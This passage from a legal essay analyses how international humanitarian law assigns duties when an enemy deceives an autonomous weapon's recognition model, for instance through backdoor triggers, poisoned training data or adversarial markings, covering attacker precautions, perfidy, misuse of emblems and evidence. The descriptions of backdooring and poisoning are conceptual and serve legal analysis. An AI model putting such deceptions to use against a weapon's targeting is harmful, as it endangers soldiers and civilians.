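Kwik therefore treats a military false positive, his term for induced friendly fire, as an attack by the deceiver. Work on hacked missiles supports him. Van Benthem (2021), in *The redirection of attacks by defending forces*, argues that turning a missile back on the side that fired it meets the treaty's definition of an attack. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a fictional case study from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, reaches the same conclusion even where a state redirects the missile to save its own civilians, if the state knows that the missile will do harm elsewhere. But a hacker who steers a missile has much finer control than someone who paints a marking, so the comparison is stronger for a backdoor than for a pattern that deceives the weapon only sometimes.

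Kwik disagrees with the Oslo Manual about the third case. Suppose an enemy uses false targets in a town to make a swarm of drones waste its ammunition, and does not care what the drones hit. If the enemy foresees that they will hit civilians, Kwik would give it the attacker's duties even though it did not intend that result. His main reason is that even the most careful owner may be unable to detect such a deception before the weapon fires, so if the duties stayed with the owner, nobody could carry them out. He also finds it odd to divide duties between armies according to intention, which is more usual in criminal trials, and notes that under the Tallinn Manual, a cyber operation is an attack if it foreseeably injures people or damages objects.

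| What the enemy does | Who has the attacker's duties under the Oslo Manual | Who has them according to Kwik |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the weapon hit the owner's forces | Enemy | Enemy |
| Intends it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately | Enemy | Enemy |
| Foresees indiscriminate strikes without intending them | Owner, as Kwik reads it | Enemy |

An enemy may be unable to foresee the harm its deception will cause. For example, it might poison a model to fire too readily a month before the owner decides where to use it. Kwik thinks it unreasonable to expect that enemy to estimate civilian losses in a battle nobody has planned yet, so he would leave the attacker's duties with the owner. It is more reasonable to expect an estimate from an enemy who uses a backdoor, because that enemy chooses when to show the trigger. This reasoning has the awkward consequence that an enemy who knows less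 about what its deception will do may have fewer duties.

Another gap arises because the treaty defines an attack as violence "against the adversary". In CCDCOE's scenario, a state hacks an incoming missile and knowingly sends it into a neighbourhood on its own territory. The scenario's analysis treats this under human rights law rather than as an attack, because the violence is not directed at the other side. By the same reasoning, an enemy whose decoys draw drones onto its own townspeople would not be attacking them, although Kwik's test seems to make it the attacker. The gap matters less for induced friendly fire, where the intended victims belong to the deceiver's adversary.

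### A convoy in a market street

Suppose the owner's three carriers are driving down a market street instead of across farmland. The enemy has put a marking on them, and the drone destroys the first carrier, killing two soldiers and five shoppers.

On Kwik's analysis, the enemy was attacking the convoy, so it owed the shoppers the precautions required of an attacker. Before using the marking, it had to check that the vehicles were military, estimate the harm to civilians, and reduce that harm where it could. Kwik suggests triggering a deception only when few civilians are nearby. With a backdoor, an enemy could do this by showing the trigger on an open road, but paint works wherever the drone finds the carrier. If the carriers spend 20 minutes of a three-hour journey in towns, and the drone is equally likely to find them at any moment, there is a one in nine chance that it will attack them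 in a town. The enemy can foresee that danger without knowing which street the attack will hit.

If the enemy went ahead expecting civilian losses that were excessive compared with the value of the carriers, its attack was indiscriminate, and the people responsible could be prosecuted for a war crime. The deaths of five shoppers do not prove this by themselves, because the test is what the enemy expected beforehand.

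An attacker must also call off an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. An enemy using a false signal can switch off the transmitter, but one that has painted a carrier can probably do nothing once the convoy reaches the market. Transmitters, however, endanger other people. *Targeting a Satellite* (Simonen, 2026) calls electronic warfare "rather indiscriminate" because interference with satellite signals often affects civilians in third countries, including in civil aviation.

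The owner was also an attacker. It launched the drone to destroy enemy vehicles, and under CCDCOE's analysis a launch is an attack even if the weapon never reaches its intended target. The owner therefore had to do what was feasible to verify the drone's targets and protect people nearby. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) says the law requires people to make assessments specific to the context. Here, that presumably means someone had to consider the market before launching the drone.

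The owner's duties began well before that day, because Article 36 of the protocol requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. Kwik accepts that an owner could carry out this review in good faith and still approve a model with a hidden backdoor, so he holds owners responsible only for deceptions they could foresee and identify. An owner who trained the model on unchecked pictures from the internet would have a weaker defence than one who had secured the data but was deceived by a very skilled enemy. In its scenario, CCDCOE adds that feasible precautions may include protecting a weapon against hacking, but concedes that no explicit state practice supports this yet.

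During the attack, the owner had to monitor the weapon and intervene if it became an unexpected danger to civilians. If the drone has no radio link, the owner would have to meet this duty before the attack, for instance by keeping the permitted area away from the market.

Under Article 51(8), these duties to civilians continue even if the enemy broke the law first. Kwik compares the situation with human shields, where an attacker may not carry out a strike that would kill too many civilians and assign the excess deaths to whoever put the civilians there. The duties also have a practical basis, because the owner is usually the only one who can stop the weapon or keep the next one on the ground. Once the owner learns that a marking deceived the first drone, it can foresee that the marking will deceive other drones with the same model. Sending them over the same town would then be much harder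 to justify.

Responsibility is less clear if the owner was careless but the enemy's deception caused the deaths. The same problem arises in CCDCOE's scenario, in the incident where a state hacks a missile and sends it into one of its own neighbourhoods. The state that fired the missile had carelessly aimed it at that neighbourhood, and the hacking state, unaware of the mistake, changed the missile's course only slightly. The analysis treats the hack as the cause of the deaths. Some legal writing suggests that carelessness breaches the duty of precaution only if it leads to harm, in which case the careless state might escape responsibility. The drone's owner would find that argument harder to make if proper testing would have revealed the weakness the enemy exploited.

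### Disguise and false protection

An enemy commits no violence by making its own tanks look friendly, so the law deals with disguise separately. Article 39 of the protocol prohibits using an opponent's flags, military emblems, insignia or uniforms during attacks, or "to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations". On that wording, an army may not paint the national emblem of a drone's owner on a tank, even if it only wants to drive past the drone.

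The United States has not joined the treaty and rejects the wider part of this ban. Its Law of War Manual, as quoted by Air University, generally prohibits enemy uniforms and insignia in combat but permits them outside combat. The American military chiefs who reviewed the treaty worried that the wider rule would outlaw infiltration by special forces. Under the American view, the tank could apparently display enemy markings to get past the drone but would have to remove them before fighting.

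Feigning protected status is more serious. Article 37 prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing opponents by making them believe that the law of war protects someone and then betraying that trust. Standard examples are pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian in order to attack. Posing as a comrade is different, because soldiers spare their own side for reasons other than a legal duty to protect it. Article 38 separately bans improper use of protective emblems such as the red cross.

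It is not settled how these rules apply to a marking that only a machine classifies as friendly. Suppose a tank has a grey blotch that people take for dirt, but the weapon's recognition model labels the tank friendly because of it. Article 39 lists flags, emblems, insignia and uniforms, and a blotch that no army has adopted is none of these. It resembles camouflage, which the treaty allows. Kwik prefers a similar view of perfidy. He thinks the ban concerns misleading a human, and that a machine cannot be fooled because it only executes its programming.

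A counterargument is that the weapon acts on its owner's behalf, so deceiving the weapon deceives the owner. Kwik acknowledges this reading of the perfidy rule. The argument is arguably stronger for Article 39, because the blotch passes the tank off as the weapon owner's in order to shield it. Also, if the ban covered only signs that people can read, it would protect soldiers less and less as armies handed recognition over to machines.

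On the wording alone, the case for treating the blotch as camouflage seems stronger. A copy of a coloured panel that the owner uses to mark its vehicles is closer to a forbidden emblem, because the owner has adopted the panel and people can recognise it. A forged friendly radio reply is harder to classify. Article 38 refers to protective "emblems, signs or signals", but Article 39 mentions neither signs nor signals, which suggests that it does not cover the reply. Digital deceptions are not generally exempt from these rules. CCDCOE's *Scenario 15* assesses cyber deceptions under both the ban on perfidy and the ban on misusing internationally recognised emblems, signs and signals.

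The deception is more serious if the model labels enemy soldiers "civilian" or "Red Cross staff" and they take advantage of the mistake to attack. Kwik thinks perfidy would be easier to argue if a human operator cancelled the strike after seeing the false label, because the enemy would then have misled a person. The enemy usually can't see which label the model gave, so it could claim protected status for its soldiers without meaning to. In his Lieber Institute essay, Kwik leaves open whether that would still be perfidy.

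### Who holds the evidence?

Kwik's test depends on what the enemy knew and wanted, which has to be proved. He suggests inferring it from the design of the deception. A backdoor gives an enemy so much control over the weapon's behaviour and timing that the result is almost certainly deliberate, whereas a crude disturbance is much weaker evidence of what its maker expected.

The weapon's owner may be the only one with the model, the sensor records and the wreckage, and the enemy can remove a deceptive marking after it has worked. The owner also has reasons to keep its records secret, since they could reveal a weakness to other enemies or show that the owner ignored a warning. An owner could even blame an enemy for its own software fault, because deception is hard to tell from malfunction without those records.

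Independent investigators may also be unable to establish who was responsible. In CCDCOE's scenario, two states struggle for control of a missile that crashes in a neighbourhood, and an inquiry cannot determine which of them controlled it at the last moment when someone could have prevented the crash. The Oslo Manual accepts that responsibility in such a case may be impossible to attribute to either side. Kwik replies that his framework is mainly for commanders who act in good faith and want to know their duties before they use a deception. The tamper-proof record of sensor and model inputs that Ruzic proposes would be more useful to a court judging the market attack, provided the owner agreed to hand it over.
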